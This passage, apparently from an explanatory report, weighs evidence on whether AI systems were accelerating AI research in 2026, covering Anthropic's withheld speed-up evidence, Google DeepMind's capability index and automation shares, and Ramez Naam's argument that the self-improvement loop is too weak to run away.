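Outsiders can't check the reported speed-up, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, as saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. The article also reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies,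 though they give it free access to their models.

### Google DeepMind's steadier numbers

Google DeepMind published a similar assessment with its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026. According to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), the company's capability index, based on 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

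This result doesn't show that the pace stayed the same. DeepMind had only about six months of data for the later period, and a 30% increase is at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and investment.

DeepMind's figures on automation suggest that people still did much of the work. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of changes needed a person's edits. The share of code changes that staff handed entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. People chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs went wrong. For its overall judgement, DeepMind relied on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists.

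Google's leaders have described the situation differently. In the same week, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting to move towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times at the end of November that such self-improvement was why DeepMind was developing models faster.

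DeepMind had released more models since the October report, so Kavukcuoglu may have been describing an acceleration that was too small to detect in September but obvious by November. But he gave no measurements, and a company trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic has good reason to advertise its progress. The October report is better evidence for the period it covers.

### Is the loop far too weak?

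In September 2026, Naam argued in a guest post on the blog Noahpinion that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. A loop that only just sustains itself has an r of 1, so if Naam's scale is comparable, his estimate implies an r of 0.1 to 0.2, below every range in the table of published estimates.

He accepts that AI already makes researchers more productive and expects it to become more autonomous. He also expects AI to far surpass people in fields such as formal mathematics, where a program can check every answer. But he thinks research in general has diminishing returns, and that a runaway loop would require a major conceptual breakthrough.

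Part of Naam's evidence is that AI seldom completes research without help. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention only 86% of the time. If a project consisted of ten such tasks, and any failure ruined it, the models would finish it only 22% of the time (0.86¹⁰). Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so this estimate is too pessimistic, but a project that takes months contains far more than ten tasks. Naam also cites a chart from Anthropic in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development tasks but completes none entirely on its own.

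These are good reasons to doubt that AI was close to running a laboratory in 2026. They are weaker evidence about r, which describes what happens after AI can do the research. An AI that needs help with every project adds little to the loop, however high r is, but the loop could strengthen quickly once AI no longer needs that help. In Tadepalli's model, the outcome depends on how fast the share of work that needs people shrinks, and a low starting point doesn't rule out an explosion.

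Naam's objection is therefore strongest against short timelines. In October 2026, the research firm Gladstone AI published interviews with specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months. For that to happen, agents that still needed human help with most projects would have to learn within a year to run months of research alone. Even then, progress on fixed hardware would keep accelerating only if r is above 1.
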